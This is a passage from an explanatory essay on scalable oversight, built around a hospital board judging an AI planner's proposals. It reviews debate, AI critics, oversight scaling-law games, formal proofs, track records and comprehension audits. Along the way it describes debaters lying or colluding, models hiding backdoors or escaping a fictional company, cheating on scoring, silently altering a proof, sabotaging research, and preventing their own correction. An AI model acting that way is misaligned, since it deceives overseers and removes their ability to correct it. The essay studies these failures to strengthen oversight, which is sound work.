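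The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge is a fast algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and list many ways practice could differ. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Splitting a claim in half also fails for predictions that involve chance. A dishonest debater could simulate the hospital's year so that every patient with an uncertain prognosis recovers. Each recovery would be plausible, but the total would be extremely improbable.

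Their one machine experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did 59.4 per cent of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole picture then each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels, six in all. With their help, the judge picked the right digit 88.9 per cent of the time. That fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit at the start. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, an advantage the hospital board would not have unless it could check the records itself.

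Unlimited computing power is the least realistic assumption. For the plan with monthly admission choices, an honest debater might have to work through all 3.5 billion sequences. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The protocols can also handle chance. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, so they can no longer focus on one small part.

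### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

Debates that do zoom in have another weakness, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of the ten claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which, so it has to guess. After a few more splits, it has almost certainly chosen a range that contains no factor.

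*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how researchers encountered this problem in 2020, when debaters defending wrong answers built long, complicated arguments that the honest side could not answer briefly. A hospital planner could similarly support the claim of no extra deaths with a thousand forecasts for small groups of patients. A statistician might be sure that the total is too good to be true but unable to say which forecasts are wrong.

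In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the opponent a new role as an *estimator*. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate repeats on that smaller claim until it reaches one that a person can judge directly. If the prover named the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

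In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true while maintaining that one of them is false and the argument therefore fails. The prover can't find the false claim either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If it does the same at the next level, the estimate is off by about one point. The dishonest prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw even from itself.

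Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can keep any dishonest prover's average reward low, using not much more computing power than the prover does. An honest prover can win, but only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In their example, two-thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

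An argument that depends on every part being true is far less stable. If each of ten parts has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10. The claim that no clause of the hospital's plan does harm has this form. For such claims ρ equals the number of parts, and the guarantee saves no work over checking each part. The protocol is still safe in these cases because it does not let a bad plan through, but it also rejects sound plans that have no stable argument. A board may find that many of the plans it wants are rejected for this reason.

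The proof also assumes that the prover knows the answers to its own smaller claims, and the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split. The July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability incorrectly.

### Critics of summaries and programs

The evidence for critiques is more concrete. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. People who could see the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. When a summary was deliberately misleading, assisted readers found the intended flaw 50 per cent more often.

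Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but were also better at criticising their own work. That is encouraging for a board whose planner keeps improving. Less encouragingly, they found no clear sign that models' ability to explain a summary's flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them as models grew. A model may therefore rate a plan as flawed because of the transfer clause without giving the board a reason it can check.

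In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied programs that ChatGPT had written for real users. To get faults with known explanations, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, by RLHF. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases.

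CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems, and longer critiques contained more of both. When reviewers started from the model's comments and deleted those they disagreed with, they caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. Human filtering therefore helps, as long as the reviewer can tell which reported bugs are real.

False alarms also take time to check. Suppose the hospital's plan has 500 clauses, of which five are harmful, and a critic flags 80 per cent of the harmful clauses and 4 per cent of the others. The board receives about 24 warnings, of which four are correct. Checking them all takes three working days if each takes an hour, which is well worth it for a plan that could kill people. But if the board has to collect records for a month to check each warning, it will check a few and guess about the rest.

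### Two debaters or one adviser

Researchers test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer before a weaker judge. Early experiments on reading comprehension gave conflicting results on whether debate helped. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports one explanation for the conflict: debate helped in a study where the judge could not read the story but could question the debaters and extend the debate until satisfied.

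*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two larger comparisons from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge sees everything, and found that the benefit was weak or absent. Part of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters finding and quoting the relevant passage for the judge. Many of these studies also required the single consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it need be.

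Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. They scored the judgements using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

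| Debating model | Judge | Problems | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

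Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. For a reward model, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a bad plan teaches the planner to produce more like it.

The critic helped only when it could tell right from wrong solutions better than the judge could alone, and in the last two pairs it could not. The judges in those pairs also often stopped checking solutions themselves. The gpt-oss judge verified the solution in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. A busy board could easily do the same with a confident AI reviewer.

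Rebuttals made no measurable difference. One critique, written before any exchange of arguments, gave the judge nearly all the benefit. This is convenient for the board, since one critique takes little effort to produce, but it means the experiment provides little support for the many-layered debates in the theory. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody trained a model on the improved labels, so it is still unknown whether they would lead to better policies.

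### How oversight changes with the capability gap

All these studies keep the capability gap between system and evaluator more or less fixed. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as that gap widens. They had many language models play four games in which one side, the *Guard*, tries to catch or resist the other, the *Houdini*. From the results they gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. The Guard has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and about a 9 per cent chance when the Houdini is rated 400 points higher.

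They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena Elo rating. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and flatten again once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. They fitted lines to the results from the four oversight games, and the slopes differed a good deal.

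| Game | What the Houdini does | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides as the killer among five villagers | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues an assigned side before the judge | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malicious function in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Guard | 9.4% |

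The last column estimates the success of *nested* oversight rather than a single contest. In nested oversight, a trusted model helps to align a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to work, so the chances multiply: four steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time all succeed only 66 per cent of the time. But smaller steps are easier, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

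A gap of 400 points in general ability means that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 per cent of the time. At that gap, oversight fails roughly nine times out of ten in three of the games. In debate it succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time, but a judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin. As the gap grows further, the estimated success rates for the other games generally keep falling, while the rate for debate settles at about 50 per cent.

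These figures are too rough to use as forecasts. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, and models that had learned deception in training might be better at it. The nested estimates extend the fitted lines and assume that the steps are independent. Some details are more hopeful than the totals. More capable models hid more working backdoors mostly because more of their backdoors worked, and those that worked were no harder to detect. In the debate game, judges improved with general ability, but debaters did not become more successful. The comparison is most useful for choosing between methods, since a board would want one in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

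### Questioning one model and dividing the work

A board with only one AI system can still cross-examine it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when this gives grounds for accepting a claim. A person repeatedly asks the system for a detail and checks it. They reject the claim if any check fails or time runs out, and accept it once enough checks have passed to meet a threshold set beforehand.

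Zhang and colleagues can limit the probability of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model says, if somebody can say how likely each check is to pass a false claim and how often people carry it out wrongly. Choosing what to check at random is one way to work out how likely a check is to pass a false claim. Suppose the claim is that the new night rota meets all 50 legal requirements. If it breaks ten of them, checking 12 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it breaks only one, the board has to check 48 to have at least the same chance of finding it.

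More checks also give a sound claim more chances to be rejected. Suppose the rota is fine, but a poor answer from the model or a mistake by the reviewer leads to rejection in 2 per cent of checks. The rota then passes all 12 checks 78 per cent of the time, but all 48 checks only 38 per cent of the time. Smaller checks help if they reduce human error enough to offset the larger number of checks.

A critic could point the board to the broken requirement, but the guarantee would then depend on the critic. Random checks do not depend on anyone's honesty, but they need a complete list to draw from, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a hospital plan might cause deaths. Zhang and colleagues' simulations replaced the person with a second language model and used two sets of very hard exam questions. The answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs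 of models.

When no single person understands a whole task, specialists may still be able to rule things out. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient but is sure that the problem is not heart disease. In their scheme, each question has *K* possible answers, exactly one of them right, and a specialist responsible for one randomly chosen answer says whether it is correct. Most of the time the specialist can only rule it out. If *q* is the share of such questions on which the AI system avoided the excluded answer, then

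estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four possible answers and a *q* of 90 per cent, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. Ruling out one answer is less informative than giving the right one, so at this accuracy the method needs nearly four times as many labels to match the precision of ordinary labelling. Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions, and also used its estimates to improve AI agents automatically.

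For the hospital, this suggests asking a pharmacist about the drug purchases and a surgeon about the operating schedule. But unlike a multiple-choice question, a plan has no single right answer, and it can cause harm that falls outside every specialist's area. Each department might correctly find nothing wrong with its own part while no department is responsible for the patients who left on page 212. Decomposition has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

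### When the helper shares the planner's faults

A copy of the planner is the critic with the most information about the planner's mistakes. Saunders and colleagues trained one model as both author and critic so that the critic would have any information the author had about its own mistakes. But a copy also lacks whatever information the planner lacks. If the planner has never inferred that the journey kills five patients, a debate between two copies is unlikely to bring it up. A different model might detect the problem, but it may be too weak to follow the rest of the plan. Boards could reasonably use both kinds of critic, as they might have an insider and an outside auditor examine the same accounts.

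Shared interests are more worrying than shared ignorance, because two models that both do better when the board approves plans have no reason to expose each other. Irving and colleagues propose making the game *zero-sum*, so that one side's gain is the other's loss and each can benefit from exposing the other's attempts to manipulate the judge. They advise against rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty, because the debaters could then agree on the same lie. They also acknowledge that a very capable model might tamper with the game so that both sides win, and that debaters that have been honest for a long time in training might lose the ability to refute lies, which would make lying a winning strategy again.

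Even with AI assistance, judges have their own weaknesses. If board members are convinced that a higher survival rate means a better hospital, a critic who disagrees has only a few sentences to change their minds. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, using several of them, and finding out which questions people judge badly. A hospital can do all of this if it has questions with known answers.

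Most of the experiments had such questions, but open-ended plans do not. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that critics might help with these plans by exposing a hidden assumption or a confused comparison. McAleese and colleagues offer some evidence. Their critic found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, although most of those tasks did not involve programming. A critic can evidently be useful outside the field it learned in, at least for faults that people recognise when they see them.

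Debate needs a further adjustment for plans that unfold over time, because nobody can debate decisions that the system has not yet made. Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate for each action, which would mean 20 debates for the monthly admission policy. They would hold these debates during training and then let the trained system act without them. A cautious board would also hold debates on real decisions, at least those it could not reverse.

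Planting faults makes it possible to test an assisted board without knowing the true value of any plan. Experts could insert harmful clauses into old hospital plans and count how many the board finds with and without a critic. McAleese and colleagues made their test harder by asking contractors to confirm that an earlier critic missed each bug at least one time in three. But people can plant only the faults they can think of, so the test leaves out harms that depend on facts nobody has discovered.

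A planner that searches for high ratings would also test the critic much harder than any contractor would. Suppose the critic catches nine in ten harmful clauses. If 10,000 drafts each contain one, about 1,000 get past it, and the planner submits the draft that the assisted board would rate highest. Developers can retrain the critic on such cases, as debate does automatically when both sides learn together, but only after somebody has noticed the harm.

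## How far can proofs, tests and track records replace judgement?

A board with an AI critic still has to decide whether the critic is right. The board would be safer with evidence that doesn't depend on how well anyone reads the plan, such as a proof that the plan has a certain property, a test of what it does, or a long record of good plans from the same system.

### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he said a printed version would be far too long for any human to check. He instead published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. Mint's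 *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

A Lean file contains a theorem in formal notation and a chain of steps leading to it. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the steps or how convincing they look. If the kernel works correctly, any theorem it accepts follows from the axioms.

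The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof because it met four conditions:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it there.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
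- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend on three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

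To guard against a dishonest author, the volunteers also ran the kernels on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Lean has had a soundness bug, which is one reason to use several kernels. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs of their own reliability, which take set theory for granted and show that neither program will ever pass an invalid argument.

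This is an exception to Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot check powerful outputs they could not have produced. People checked this output without following the argument, but only for one property, which mathematicians had defined precisely long before.

A sound kernel also avoids the selection effect that makes high scores misleading. Suppose a system attempts 4,000 problems, solves 300 and writes plausible but wrong proofs for the other 3,700. If human reviewers wrongly accept one in 20 of the wrong proofs, they accept 185 of them, and about 38 per cent of the accepted proofs are wrong even if they accept every correct one. The kernel would accept none of the wrong proofs, however many the system wrote. A search can still exploit a mistake in the statement being proved.

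### What outsiders have confirmed in OpenAI's release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Around 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half the results had appeared without full verification.

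Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some to repair a proof and one only to correct a citation. A mathematician at Cornell told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find further errors.

Lean code was not enough either. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the Xena post as saying that, for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved" would have been wrong about 13 per cent of the time. On 12 November, Xena noted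 that in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

The best-known result in the release, a weak form of the Riemann Hypothesis, has had the most human attention. The full hypothesis puts all the important zeros of a certain function on the line where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript claims only that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported on 19 October 2026 that human experts had unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. One of them was Alexander Dunn, whose earlier work the proof draws on, as Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Three days later he said he believed a second manuscript, with a weaker limit of 11/12, was correct. He and others were still reviewing it, according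 to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*.

Alpöge's theorem has since settled both claims, because if every such zero has real part 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8. The theorem does not show that OpenAI's arguments for the claims are valid.

The other results have received little confirmation for a release of this size. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the 372 families for reusable ideas but did not certify the proofs. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) includes a colleague's account of a mathematician who tried to read a paper on a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would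 have thrown it away.

Other AI systems can help with the reading, but they miss errors too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how a system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, a model repaired a proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the repaired proof. A few case studies cannot show how often OSVerify itself misses errors.

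### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel cannot detect when a formal theorem differs from the one its readers have in mind. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) suggests how often this happens even to careful people. Its creators translated 50 theorems from this leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI systems then found mistranslations in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Another collection, with 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 fixes of this kind.

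Mathematicians had already tried to make these statements exact. "The plan does no serious harm to patients" is far less exact, so a board that turned it into formal notation should expect to get it wrong more often.

A valid formal proof can also make a faulty explanation beside it seem verified. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to put into Lean a short argument meant to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was valid and proved a true theorem, but the written argument was still wrong.

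Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean code requires five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong.

If a system gave a hospital board a formal proof along with ten pages explaining why its plan is safe, the board would read the ten pages. The proof would support only its own formal conclusion, and the ten pages could still contain errors. A proof also doesn't cover anything left out of the theorem. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI released in August used earlier ideas without properly citing them, and a proof checker would not detect missing citations.

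### Proving things about a plan

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how actions affect the world. A *specification* states formally which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability. People would examine the model and the specification but would not have to follow the planner's reasoning.

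The hospital's transfer clause shows what could go wrong. Suppose the board's specification is that no more than 50 patients a year die in the hospital. The plan sends 40 very ill patients elsewhere and leaves 30 deaths in the hospital, so a verifier could correctly certify it. The board notices and rewrites the specification to count everyone who would have been admitted, wherever they end up. If the world model omits the risk of the journey to the next city, it predicts 30 deaths in the hospital and 20 elsewhere. That makes exactly 50, so the plan passes again, even though the journey actually kills five more patients.

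The second failure is harder to fix, because it requires knowledge of the world and not just clearer wording. Let *p* be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the world model is right, and *q* the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

chance of harm ≤ *p* + *q*.

A proof may certify that a plan has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing if the model it relies on is right. This gives little assurance if there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is wrong, because the total chance of failure could still be about 5 per cent. Estimating the chance that the model is wrong takes judgement, since a proof within the model can't establish it. A planner that searches for certifiable plans will also tend to find those that pass because of the model's mistakes, just as a search for highly rated plans tends to find those that raters have misjudged.

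Supporters of the approach have reasonable replies. Engineers already have good models of some systems, such as electricity grids. A system can watch for events that its world model ruled out and hand control to a simpler backup when one occurs. Many experts can also examine one specification that thousands of plans will share, as they did with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. For a hospital, this suggests starting with properties such as safe drug doses and minimum staffing, and leaving "no extra deaths anywhere" to other methods.

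The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Davidad designed. It aims to build tools for writing such models and specifications, and an AI "gatekeeper" that uses them to check other systems. Nobody has published a certificate of this kind for an institution as open-ended as a hospital. The Riemann proof suggests that writing and checking enormous proofs is no longer the main obstacle. The main obstacles now are the world model and the specification, and there the evidence from the *Annals* theorems is not encouraging.

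### What experiments can settle

If the board can't prove that a plan is good, it may be able to try part of it. How much a trial would reveal depends on the kind of claim, as Carlsmith argued in a 2025 essay about using AI systems for alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend). The easiest tasks to evaluate are those that aim to raise a measurable number. Next comes what he calls empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science in that experiments can check its predictions, and people have a fairly good record of judging such work. Conceptual research is much harder to evaluate, because often people can only think about it, and they disagree about which existing work is good.

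The research agents that Anthropic used to improve weak-to-strong training had the easiest kind of task, with a score for every attempt, and far outperformed the human researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues set Claude Opus 4.8 agents a more open-ended task by giving them the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the two studies used different models. Still, Carlsmith's distinction would predict this contrast, since the agents in the second study could run the experiments but had no score for the quality of the finished research.

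The hospital's plan contains both kinds of claim. The board could try the new night rota on four wards and count medication errors, but no trial would show how much discomfort a faster recovery is worth, or whether the hospital owes more to its own patients than to those in the next city.

Carlsmith suggests using large amounts of automated empirical research to improve how people evaluate everything else, rather than making conceptual work wait for human researchers. This would include improving methods for detecting deception and for studying how training generalises. That order seems sensible, but it assumes that the automated researchers are not sabotaging their results, a possibility he first sets aside and later treats as a serious problem.

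The gap between AI's performance on work that can be tested and work that can't may grow. In response to the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky predicted that its methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", as thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests this ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could settle famous conjectures and still struggle to plan a wedding. A hospital's AI planner might then become superb at the measurable parts of a plan and improve much less at the rest, while presenting both equally well.

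Even a test with a clear score can require judgement. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR gave a range for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the estimate depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model tries 100 tasks of the same length. It solves 45 properly, passes 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and fails 35. Its success rate is 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 65 per cent if it counts as success, and 56 per cent if the testers leave those attempts out. The model's time horizon is below that task length under the first method and above it under the other two.

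None of the three is correct for every purpose. A developer who wants to know whether the model can be trusted with such work should count cheating as failure. One who wants to know how dangerous the model might be has reason not to, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. The same question arises in a hospital trial if staff on the test wards send their sickest patients to other wards. Whoever runs the trial has to notice the transfers and then decide how to count those patients.

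### How much a clean record proves

A track record avoids examining each plan at all. The board trusts the next proposal because the earlier ones turned out well, and statistics puts a limit on how far that trust should go. If each plan has an independent chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* plans in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest failure rate that a clean record cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the *p* for which this chance is 5 per cent:

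(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

After 300 plans without a failure, the board can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This follows from the *rule of three*, which sets the limit at about 3 divided by the number of plans, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. But at a failure rate of 1 per cent, another 100 plans would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

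| Similar plans so far, all successful | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of a failure in the next 100 plans at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The table's figures apply only to plans similar to those already tried. Suppose 290 of the 300 successful plans were staff rotas and ten reorganised a whole ward. For the next ward reorganisation, the relevant record is ten plans, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent. If the system then proposes a new admissions policy for the entire region, it may have no relevant record. The count is also reliable only if somebody would have noticed each failure. If nobody followed the transferred patients, several of the 300 plans recorded as successes could have killed people.

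Soares listed precedent as one of three grounds for trusting a plan, but thinks it fails where people would need it most. A system builds up its record while it is too weak, or too closely confined, to do irreversible harm. The first case in which it could do such harm therefore differs from every case in the record, because the system has more options and may detect that it does. A record of 300 good rotas is limited evidence of how the system would act then, just as 300 honest days are limited evidence about a bank clerk who has never had the key to the vault.

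The usual reply is to move in small steps, as Carlsmith suggests, and give the system more important work only after good results at the previous stage.

This works well against faults that grow with the size of the task, because the board will see harm increasing as plans get larger and can stop in time. It works poorly against faults that appear only past some threshold, as when a system behaves well until it can prevent its own correction. High-stakes decisions also tend to be rarer, so a track record takes longer to build. A hospital that writes one rota a week collects 300 in about six years, but if it changes its admissions policy once a decade, it would need 3,000 years to collect 300 changes. Pooling the experience of 300 hospitals would help, provided they don't all adopt the plan at once. If they do, a fault they share will appear in all of them before anyone has learned from the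 first.

### Auditing the people who approve the work

Tests and track records both rely on people who understand what they are approving, and such people seem to be getting harder to find. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that leading AI companies report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, and quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well, without being much faster on average. Their own analysis of open-source AI projects found that people were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm its overseers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

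Their remedy resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Independent auditors choose an important piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the team responsible for it, who may not use AI during the meeting. Together, the team must show a thorough understanding of the design, what the code does and how the work was done. They need only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. If the team fails, it must stop developing that piece of work, and hold back any release that depends on it, until it passes. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw releases already made. Teams could appeal.

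This proposal for pausing AI development depends on whether anybody understands the work, whereas others, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, depend on what a model can do or how much computing power it uses. Auditors can check for understanding before they know whether the work is dangerous, and the threat of an audit might also make researchers read more carefully. But auditors can examine only a sample. If they chose 30 contributions at random from a large number and every team passed, it would still be possible, by the rule of three, that teams could not explain almost one contribution in ten.

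Alpöge's proof might well fail such an audit, since he published it before he had mastered the mathematics around it. This hardly matters for the proof, because the kernel checked every step. A new training method has no kernel to check it, so the evidence for it depends more on how well the people responsible understand it.

That understanding can still be incomplete. A board could explain every clause of the hospital's plan, including the one on page 212, without knowing that the journey kills five patients. The audits also do not require researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does, beyond what is generally known in the industry. Bodkin and colleagues had little choice, because nobody could pass a stricter test. But a team could therefore pass without knowing anything about what its model has worked out and not reported.

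## Can limits on the search make an imperfect evaluator sufficient?

Critics, proofs and audits are all meant to help evaluators judge the plan better. A developer can instead leave the evaluator as it is and limit the search, so that the evaluator's mistakes are less likely to determine which plan the system chooses. For example, the system could choose a fairly good plan from among those that experienced managers might have written, though it might then miss the best plan.

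KL penalties and early stopping both limit the search. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the distance a KL penalty measures isn't directly connected to how dangerous a policy is or how hard it is to supervise. Other proposals base the limit on something the evaluator knows more about, such as where the plans come from or which steps make sense to it.

### Drawing from the top of a trusted source

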